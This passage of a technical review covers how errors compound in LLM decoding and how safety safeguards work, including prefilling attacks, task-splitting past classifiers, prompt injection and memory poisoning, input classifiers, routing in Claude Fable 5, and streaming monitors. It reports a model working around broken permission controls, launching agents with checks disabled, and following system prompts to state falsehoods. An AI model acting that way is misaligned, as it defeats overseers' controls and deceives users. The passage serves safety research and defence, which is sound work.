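Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that $k$ grows slowly or levels off, reasoning that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. That's plausible for some tasks, but their 9% figure is weak evidence for it. If the share of key tokens were constant, $k$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and the decline would still be exponential. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

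Their account of what happens after a serious mistake is more useful for safety. A wrong key token commits the model to a wrong line, and later tokens stay consistent with it, so the rest of the response is fluent but wrong. A given number of bad tokens is therefore concentrated in fewer responses, each with a longer bad stretch.

### When the model corrects itself

The simplest reply to LeCun is that models correct themselves. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed*, an online discussion from 2023, the writer Gwern points to "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The model may write down a wrong estimate, then correct it before giving its final answer. The chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which can't happen if errors are permanent.

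Another participant accepted this but defended a weaker version of LeCun's claim. Even a small difference between the model's predictions and human writing adds up over a long text, so the model eventually has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. It might handle such text well, but its training doesn't guarantee that. A third participant replied that the text only has to make sense, which it can do without resembling any particular human document.

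The defender of LeCun predicted that models would recover well from the kinds of mistake that people make and correct in public, such as grammatical slips, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. Models would recover badly where the training data contains few corrections. This matters for safety because harmful answers that break off after one sentence and turn into a refusal are rare on the internet.

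### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

In the main phase of training, a language model predicts each token of a human-written text from the words that came before it. If it guesses wrong, the next prediction still starts from the correct prefix. In use, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, a term unrelated to readers' exposure to harmful text.

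The same problem affects imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets few examples of a car about to leave the road, so it doesn't learn how to recover when its own small errors take it there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

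The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step for as long as it has matched the expert. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of $T$ steps, an error at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon.$$

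With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this worst case produces on average about 5 wrong tokens in a 100-token response and 368 in a 1,000-token response, so a response ten times as long has about 75 times as many wrong tokens. LeCun's formula describes the same process but gives the probability that a response has no wrong tokens.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that errors do grow that fast on some tasks. But they also prove a better bound, $uT\varepsilon$, for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and errors grow only in proportion to length.

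Their training method, DAgger, aims to lower the error rate in those situations. The learner acts, an expert labels the right action for every situation it reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, it trains the model on its own outputs. But it normally gives the whole response one score, without identifying which token was the mistake.

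The quadratic bound also depends on how one measures the training error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses plain imitation with logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. It finds that the amount of training data required for a given performance need not grow with the length of the task. The result assumes that the learner's possible policies include the expert's own, and it covers experts who always act the same way in a given situation, whereas human writers are much less predictable.

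### How fast errors grow in practice

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the growth in GPT-2, a model from 2019, using its 117-million-parameter version. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a maximum of 512. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia stood in for a perfect writer. If $R$ is the model's total error on its own text, and $\varepsilon$ is its average error per token on correct prefixes, then the excess accumulated error over $l$ tokens is

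$$\frac{R-l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}\times100\%.$$

A score of zero means that mistakes cause no further mistakes. GPT-2 scored 61% when it always chose the most likely token and 39% when it sampled at temperature 1. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew almost with the square of the length, as the theory allows. Even so, the total was only about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, compared with hundreds of times in the worst case at this length.

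Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, misses this effect because it tests the model only on correct prefixes. A safety test has the same weakness if it checks only how a model continues harmless text.

Two 2026 papers on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, found exposure bias in newer models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the error accumulated on correct prefixes with the error accumulated on the model's own prefixes, and found that the gap widened as responses got longer. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced exposure bias by training the small model to match the larger one's intermediate layers as well as its final output. All these studies measure how far a model departs from a reference model, which needn't be harmful, so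 their growth rates don't apply directly to safety.

### Is ordinary decoding open-loop?

Amo Alonso and Pavone call autoregressive decoding an "open-loop controller", in which early errors compound irreversibly. It is open-loop in the sense that nothing compares the model's output with a target and corrects the difference. The same article also describes generation as a feedback loop. This is consistent, because the model's output does return as its input, so each token depends on the ones before it.

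The claim is fair if it means that ordinary decoding contains no separate safety controller. But "irreversibly" is too strong, because although basic decoding never deletes a token, a model can write "that was wrong" and then give the right answer. How reliably a model corrects itself this way depends on its training, and the designer can't set the strength of the correction directly, as an engineer sets a controller's gain.

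Diffusion models instead start with noise in every position of a text or image and update the whole sequence at each step, so they can revise earlier choices based on later ones. Masked decoding, a related method, fills in a few blank positions at a time. It can write the end of a sentence before the beginning, but in its basic form it can't change a position once it has been filled.

Being able to revise doesn't guarantee a better result. Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce a comparison in which the error of autoregressive decoding rose early and then levelled off at a high value. The error of a text diffusion model fell slowly and stayed high for most of the process. A third system, which corrected its course towards a target at every step, finished with about a tenth of the error of either. The comparison measured distance from the desired output, not harm. A diffusion model could just as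 easily revise its text towards a harmful answer if the request calls for one.

### Recovery does not undo exposure

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, returns to an exponential limit by assuming that later tokens never repair an earlier error. He also assumes that at every step there is at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of an error large enough to make the whole output unacceptable. The chance $F$ that a response of $L$ tokens is acceptable then satisfies

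$$F\le\gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L},$$

where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and falls as earlier errors cause new ones. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, the limit at 1,000 tokens is 37%, as in LeCun's argument.

Both assumptions are doubtful for ordinary correctness. A reader of "your flight is on Monday; sorry, Tuesday" ends up with the right day, and some tokens, such as the second half of a common word, carry almost no risk. Majumdar does allow for outside correction, and shows that occasional repairs by a perfect checker slow the decline. He expects this to work better for code than for poetry, because a checker can find a missing bracket nearby but can't assess a poem's overall effect from its first half. Similarly, a safety checker can detect a slur at once but may need several paragraphs to detect that harmless-looking steps together explain how to build a weapon.

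For exposure, the assumption that nothing later repairs an error is correct. Once somebody has read a dangerous instruction, an apology in the next sentence doesn't remove it from their memory. A model with two states, safe and unsafe, shows the difference that this makes. Suppose that safe text turns unsafe with probability $a=0.0005$ at each token, and that unsafe text returns to safe with probability $b=0.05$. An unsafe passage then lasts 20 tokens on average. In the long run the two kinds of change balance, so the unsafe share $p$ satisfies $a(1-p)=bp$, which gives

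$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{0.0005}{0.0505}\approx1\%.$$

The chance that a response starting in the safe state turns unsafe at least once in 1,000 tokens is

$$1-(1-a)^{1000}=1-0.9995^{1000}\approx39\%.$$

The return probability $b$ doesn't appear in this formula. The table gives the result of changing each probability for responses of 1,000 tokens.

| Chance of turning unsafe, per token | Chance of returning, per token | Responses with any unsafe text | Average unsafe tokens per response | Responses still unsafe at the last token |
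|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 39% | 213 | 39% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 39% | 9.7 | 1.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 39% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.00025 | 0.05 | 22% | 4.9 | 0.5% |

Faster recovery makes unsafe passages much shorter but no less common. Making them less common requires lowering the chance that the text turns unsafe. Whether length or frequency matters more depends on the harm. Two seconds of insulting text is better than a page of it, but a card number is only 16 digits long, so even a short passage can reveal all of it. These figures count text that the model generates, so a product that checks text before showing it can keep exposure below 39%.

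A designer can estimate both probabilities from responses in which reviewers have marked the unsafe passages. $a$ is the number of times the text turned unsafe divided by the number of safe tokens, and $b$ is the number of times it returned to safe divided by the number of unsafe tokens. The designer can then check whether the share of responses with any unsafe text follows $1-(1-a)^n$ at different lengths. Miranda proposes a similar comparison for correctness, between LeCun's curve and a two-state model with recovery, but hasn't yet reported results.

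The share may well level off sooner than the formula predicts. If 1% of requests carried all the risk, with a chance of 0.05 per token, the average chance across all requests would still be 0.0005 per token. But only about 1% of responses would turn unsafe, and those would be unsafe about half the time. In such a product, finding the risky requests would help more than watching every response equally closely.

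### Safety training and the first few tokens

The chance of turning unsafe also varies with position. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models and versions without safety training predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin a refusal.

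Another of their experiments supports this reading. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to about 69% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I cannot fulfill", the figure fell to about 5%. Once the refusal had begun, the model's ordinary tendency to write consistent text was usually enough to continue it.

The same tendency works against safety when an answer begins harmfully. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer and the model continues it. The safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully in about 42% of cases when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and in about 57% when given 40. An unlucky first token from the decoder could have a similar effect. In the two-state model, this means that the chance of returning to safe text is low after a harmful opening.

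Qi and colleagues then trained the model on answers that begin with harmful text and turn into a refusal, a correction that ordinary training data lacks. The method resembles DAgger, except that the researchers wrote the harmful beginnings instead of collecting them from the model. Success rates for the same prefilling attacks fell below 5%. The improvement was smaller for an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, whose success rate fell from about 37% to about 18%.

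Those models are now old, but later work found the same weakness in newer ones and looked for ways to make models refuse further into a response. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* trains a model to backtrack. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) left the weights unchanged and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, which prompted the model to reassess what it was writing. Models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, then refused almost every time, even after thousands of tokens of harmful text. In ordinary decoding they had usually kept writing, although they could still detect the harm at that depth.

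## Acting before generation: screening, instructions and routing

The safest time to stop a harmful answer is before the model writes any of it, because nothing later in the pipeline can undo exposure to it. Acting this early also saves computation, since the system doesn't generate text that it then discards. For some harms, it may be the only real chance to intervene. A program that encrypts every file on a server looks much the same whether the user wants to protect the files or hold them for ransom. The request may reveal the user's purpose even though the finished code might not.

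In exchange, the designer has to act on a prediction about an answer that doesn't exist yet. Each choice relies on a different prediction.

| Choice | Prediction it relies on | How a wrong prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score the request | The request reveals how harmful the answer would be | A miss leaves no sign at the time; the cost of a false alarm depends on the next step |
| Refuse | Any answer would be worse than none | A harmless user gets nothing |
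| Add instructions | The model will follow them, and they will suit the reply | The model ignores them, or becomes too cautious |
| Restrict tools | The task won't need the missing tools | The task stalls, or the agent does harm with a tool it still has |
| Route to another model | The other model can't give dangerous help | A harmless user gets a weaker answer, or an attacker gets a useful one |
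| Route to a closer check | The first score has flagged nearly all the harm | Harmless users wait, and the second check never sees the first one's misses |

### Training an input classifier and setting its threshold

An input classifier learns from labelled examples, so someone must first define the labels. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Staff write a constitution, a set of rules that separates allowed content from content to block, and ask internal and external experts to comment on it. They then develop training data from the rules, train a smaller model on that data, and check that the model still triggers on harmful requests. If the classifier blocks too much, they rewrite the rules and retrain it.

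A classifier needs more than rules to recognize disguised requests. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, describes how developers started with a collection of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the attacks that most concerned the company. They then added new attacks from automated attackers over several rounds. They gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which they consider the main route to widespread abuse.

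The trained classifier scores each request, and the system acts on any request above a threshold. To choose the threshold, a designer can run the classifier on ordinary harmless traffic and find the score that only, say, 0.1% of requests exceed. The designer then counts how many known harmful requests exceed it. If too few do, the designer has to lower the threshold, and more harmless requests will exceed it too. The harmless sample needs to be large, because 0.1% of 10,000 requests is only 10, and chance could easily make that 6 or 14.

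How low the threshold should go depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the score is an accurate probability $p$ that the request is harmful, a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and wrongly blocking a harmless request costs $C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is the better choice when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

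If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, it will block some requests that are more than 99% likely to be harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends much the same policy without the algebra. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), because an attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that is probably harmless.

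### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it flags something rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is

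$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.001\times0.9999}\approx\frac{95}{1{,}095}\approx9\%.$$

Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes this. Even if a classifier caught all 100, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

General-purpose models that act as screens can be much further from that target. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which five models judged harmless comparison items and stand-ins for toxins. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught the most stand-ins, 78%, but flagged 18% of the harmless items. At those rates, if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 2,300 of its flags would be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1% of each kind, so its verdicts did not help distinguish them. These rates exclude items on which a model gave no verdict, and Claude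 Opus 4.8 gave verdicts on only 29 of the toxin stand-ins, compared with 100 for Haiku.

If the system in the worked example refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 1,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Help with a biological weapon easily meets this threshold, but an insulting joke may not. Suspending an account over a single flag would also be a mistake, since about 91% of the flags are false alarms.

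Routing makes the same classifier's false positives less harmful. If flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being blocked, most of the 1,000 harmless users still get a usable answer. This lowers $C_{\text{block}}$ in the threshold formula, so the designer can flag more requests. However, the 95 harmful requests also get an answer, which loses some of the benefit of blocking, and the designer has to be confident that the second model's answers won't help those users much.

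The alternative is to check the flagged requests more closely. This second check examines only 1,095 of the million requests, and about one in 12 of those is harmful, so it can be slower and use more compute per request than the first screen. If it kept 95% of the harmful requests and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, about 64% of the requests still flagged would be harmful. Fable 5.1's defence against cyberattacks works this way, with a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier.

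### When one request has both harmless and harmful answers

No threshold can separate dual-use requests that are worded the same. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The second, high-risk dual use, includes activities such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. The company states that legitimate and harmful cases in this category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A classifier can't verify a user's claim to have permission. Fable 5 therefore blocks these requests, and Anthropic runs separate programmes that vet professionals before giving them wider access.

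When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, another feature of the request can sometimes serve as a proxy. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who have only the compiled version are more often attackers. This rule is sensible, though it also blocks honest researchers who don't have the source.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that are each legitimate. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It reported 11 possible breaches, and in 10 of them the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. The testers didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task.

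OpenAI responded to ambiguous requests by changing what the model learns to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two prompts about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more like a plan. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. The information would have been equally dangerous in either case, so the tone of the request was a poor guide to the risk of answering.

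Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning scores each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards their product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

For example, a complete set of dangerous instructions with $h=1$ and $s=0$ gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ gets 0.1, while a safe general explanation with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ gets 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the explanation. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of reaching the same goal. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially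 easier.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four answers to each. According to an automated judge, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. The safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the researchers believe the extra failures were mostly minor.

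Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, reached a similar verdict on answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

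When GPT-5 failed, its answers were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An input filter can't make the requests it misses less harmful in this way, because they go to the model unchanged. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise tries to improve safe answers instead of only producing refusals.

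Safe-completion training, like other safety training, is feedforward within a single reply, so the model still has to predict what an answer would enable. But it needs less information about the user, because it can leave out the dangerous details no matter who is asking.

### Adding instructions and restricting tools

Developers can use a system prompt to ask for similar caution without retraining the model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions on the company's chat site improved its handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. This is evidence that instructions can make up for some weaknesses in training.

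But a model that readily follows instructions will also follow bad ones. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 more often complies with system prompts that instruct it to state falsehoods when it judges the harm to be low. An instruction also gives no signal when it fails, so the designer can detect the failure only by examining replies, which is a form of feedback.

Restricting tools is more dependable, if ordinary software enforces the limit. An assistant that is only comparing flight prices doesn't need access to a payment card, and without that access no instruction on a fare page can make it send the card number to a stranger. The designer has to predict which tools the task will need. Allowing too few is usually obvious because the task stops, but allowing too many is harder to notice, since an assistant with permission to send email can leak a document in an ordinary message.

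GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review of current practice, treats access control as one of two main safeguards at deployment, alongside monitoring. Access limits can fail if the agent can change them. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission controls, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task, but they are a good reason to keep the controls where the agent cannot change them.

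### How Claude Fable 5 routes flagged requests

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of routing. At launch, Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal. It reported that routing occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both correct flags and false alarms. It deliberately blocked almost all biology requests so that people in other fields could have the model sooner.

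The model that receives a flagged request now depends on the request's subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Neither fallback model answers attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. In the cyber capability tests in Anthropic's system card, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, but an attacker whose request isn't flagged still gets the stronger model.

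*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) measured how refusals affect harmless users by giving Fable 5 eight sets of biomedical questions. The model refused 17.4% of MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 99.4% of RareBench, in which the task is to diagnose rare diseases from symptoms. Opus 4.8 refused 0.4% of MedQA and none of RareBench. Difficulty doesn't explain the MedQA result, since 83% of the questions that Fable 5 missed, mostly by refusing, were answered correctly by all three comparison models.

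These refusals were false positives from the user's point of view, because the questions were harmless. But Anthropic had intended to block nearly all biology, so the classifier was largely following its rules, and a more accurate classifier with the same rules would have blocked the questions too. There was still some inconsistency, as Fable 5 answered two of three RareBench cases of Marfan syndrome in the same subset and refused the other.

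A smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, supports the same conclusion. The model blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions per subject, the difference between biology and virology could be chance, but the difference from mathematics is too large to be chance.

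Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of routing. All 1,945 refusals they received came back under Fable 5's name, so they concluded that Anthropic's system was blocking answers without passing the questions to another model. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in a developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that software connecting directly to the model must request the fallback in each call or it will receive a refusal. The researchers' calls probably didn't request it, which would explain why none were routed. The same classifier therefore led to weaker answers for chat users and refusals for developers who hadn't requested the fallback.

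How these measures work also depends on which platform supplies the model. In June the automatic fallback worked on Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon's cloud, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Developers using those three services had to build the fallback into their own software. When Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, its own services received the new version before those three.

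That update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mainly because the rules now describe harmless uses in more detail. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The figure covers use of Anthropic's products, so it can't be applied directly to the MedQA or RareBench results, which predate the change. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. The head of one company told Axios that such interventions were partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

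In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Three practical details affect how well routing works:

- A false alarm can cost more than one answer. After a switch, the conversation stays on the older model by default. If the user switches back, the flagged message is still in the history and may trigger the classifier again.
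- Users need to know that a switch has happened. At first, Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing advanced AI models were invisible. Anthropic made them visible after researchers complained, as Fortune (2026) reported. Silent routing hides false alarms from the people best able to report them.
- A quick verdict helps attackers too, because each block tells them that a phrasing failed. Anthropic originally charged nothing for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for such blocks in some categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

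### Text that arrives during a task

A feedforward measure for an agent has to screen every document, search result and tool output before the model reads it, because each one is a new input. Screening a harmless request to book a flight finds nothing, but several steps later the agent may open a fare page that contains planted instructions. Anthropic's checks on the Fable models cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

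Repeated screening also makes false alarms more likely. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per item and independent errors, an agent that reads 50 harmless items has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that reads 200 has an 18% chance. Refusing the whole task whenever an item is flagged would make long tasks unreliable. The system could instead discard the flagged item, or let the agent read it only after removing any tool that could send data or spend money.

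Actual rates can be far higher than 0.1%. *SkillSecurer* (2026) examines skills, which are files of instructions that people download to teach an agent a task. It cites false-positive rates of 42.4% and 84.0% for two other scanners on skills that were probably harmless. Its own scanner flagged 45 of 130 such skills (34.6%). Human reviewers rejected only 13 of the 87 individual warnings, so many of the flagged skills contained something risky, even without an intentional attack. Some of the other scanners' supposed errors may also have been real findings, since the skills they flagged were only probably harmless.

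The choice of test data can hide a detector's false positives. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector for attacks that plant text in an agent's stored memory. The detector's original false-positive rate was measured on sessions that contained planted text but in which the attack had failed. On ordinary sessions, where memory held only facts such as meeting times and project deadlines, the detector flagged every case in which the agent recalled a fact and then sent a message, whether it had recalled one fact or five. Some models never sent a message in these tests and so never triggered the detector, while others routinely looked up a fact first and triggered it constantly. A designer who changes the model behind an agent therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate again, even if the detector and the documents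 stay the same.

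## Acting during generation: monitors that stop a response

Some harm becomes visible only as the model writes, for example when a disguised request gets past the input filter but its purpose is obvious in the answer. A streaming monitor can stop such a response before most of the harmful text is written, although an unfinished response is difficult to judge.

### What a prefix leaves out

A monitor that reads "how to overdose" may stop the response there, even if the rest would have been about preventing overdoses. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why streaming monitors block so many harmless answers. A monitor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and judge a harmful response safe because it has read only the harmless opening. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a response that begins by calling poaching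 illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway.

A classifier that works well on complete responses can therefore do badly on partial ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify complete responses, then ran it on each response as it grew. The share of harmless responses it flagged rose from 6.7% to 36.8%, while the share of harmful ones it missed fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

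Part of that rise occurs because the monitor has more chances to be wrong. By the usual convention, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows, a response counts as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time, so one mistaken score among hundreds is enough to flag a safe response. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that checks text sentence by sentence, reports an even larger effect in one widely used classifier. That classifier did very well on the complete responses in the paper's test set but flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point before the end.

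Developers have responded by training monitors directly on prefixes, which requires deciding how a prefix should be judged. In boundary detection, the monitor learns to judge whether the text so far is harmful, while in forecasting it learns to predict how harmful the finished response will be.

### Detecting the point where a response turns harmful

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a boundary detector, and later monitors are often compared with it. Alibaba's Qwen team released it in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It runs as a separate model beside the one it monitors. It first checks the user's request, then reads the answer one token at a time and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe.

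To train such a monitor, developers need to know where each harmful response turns harmful, and human annotators rarely agree on the exact token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method with two tests:

1. Several language models continue the response from a given prefix, and a classifier judges the completed versions. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
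2. A large language model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next. The prefix passes if this judge finds it unsafe as it stands.

The boundary is the first token at which the prefix passes both tests. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and the earlier ones count as safe. Without the second test, the method would place many boundaries too early, because language models can produce harmful continuations even when the text so far is harmless.

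Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after two successive tokens get a bad label, which filters out isolated errors. Qwen tested it on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the sentence where the harm began. The first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The monitor did less well on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, which tends to be informal and unstructured. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these. On standard tests, it scored on average only about two points below Qwen's classifier for complete text.

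Reading each token once also saves computation. A classifier that rereads the whole response after every 32 tokens would process almost 17,000 tokens to monitor a 1,000-token response.

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on simpler labels. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each training response, and the researchers then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. They labeled words such as "of" and "the" as harmless in every sentence.

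A monitor that learned only these labels would know little about how responses turn out. During training, a second scorer therefore judges the whole response, and the monitor pays a penalty if the two disagree. If $h$ is the score for the whole response and $m$ is the highest score of any token, the penalty is

$$-\log(1-h+hm).$$

When $h=0.9$ and $m=0.1$, the response looks harmful but no token does, and the penalty is 1.66. Raising $m$ to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.09. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the penalty cut the share of harmful responses missed from 7.6% to 2.8%, but raised the share of harmless responses flagged from 0.7% to 2.3%. Only the token scorer runs after training.

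The monitor stops a response once it has flagged $k$ tokens in total, a rule Li and colleagues call delay-$k$. As they raised $k$, the share of flagged responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small $k$ for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people more. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response. These figures come from test data the researchers built the same way as the training data, so the monitor may well perform worse in a product.

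The labels help explain why the two monitors count alarms differently. Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained on labels that mark every token after the boundary as unsafe, so a correct alarm should continue, and waiting for a second one delays the stop very little. The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on labels that alternate between harmful and harmless words within a harmful sentence. If it required several alarms in a row, a harmless word such as "of" could reset the count.

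A pure boundary detector can't prevent the first harmful words, because it has nothing to detect until the model has written them. In the earlier two-state model, the detector shortens unsafe passages without making them less common. A product that streams text to the reader will therefore expose at least a few harmful tokens each time, unless it buffers the text until the monitor has checked it.

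### Forecasting the rest of the response

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, which is designed to act before the boundary. The paper gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may classify this as safe because it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high harm score because most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

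For a request $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$ of $t$ tokens, StreamGuard estimates the value

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\left[O(x,\,y_{\le t}\,\Vert\,\tilde y)\right].$$

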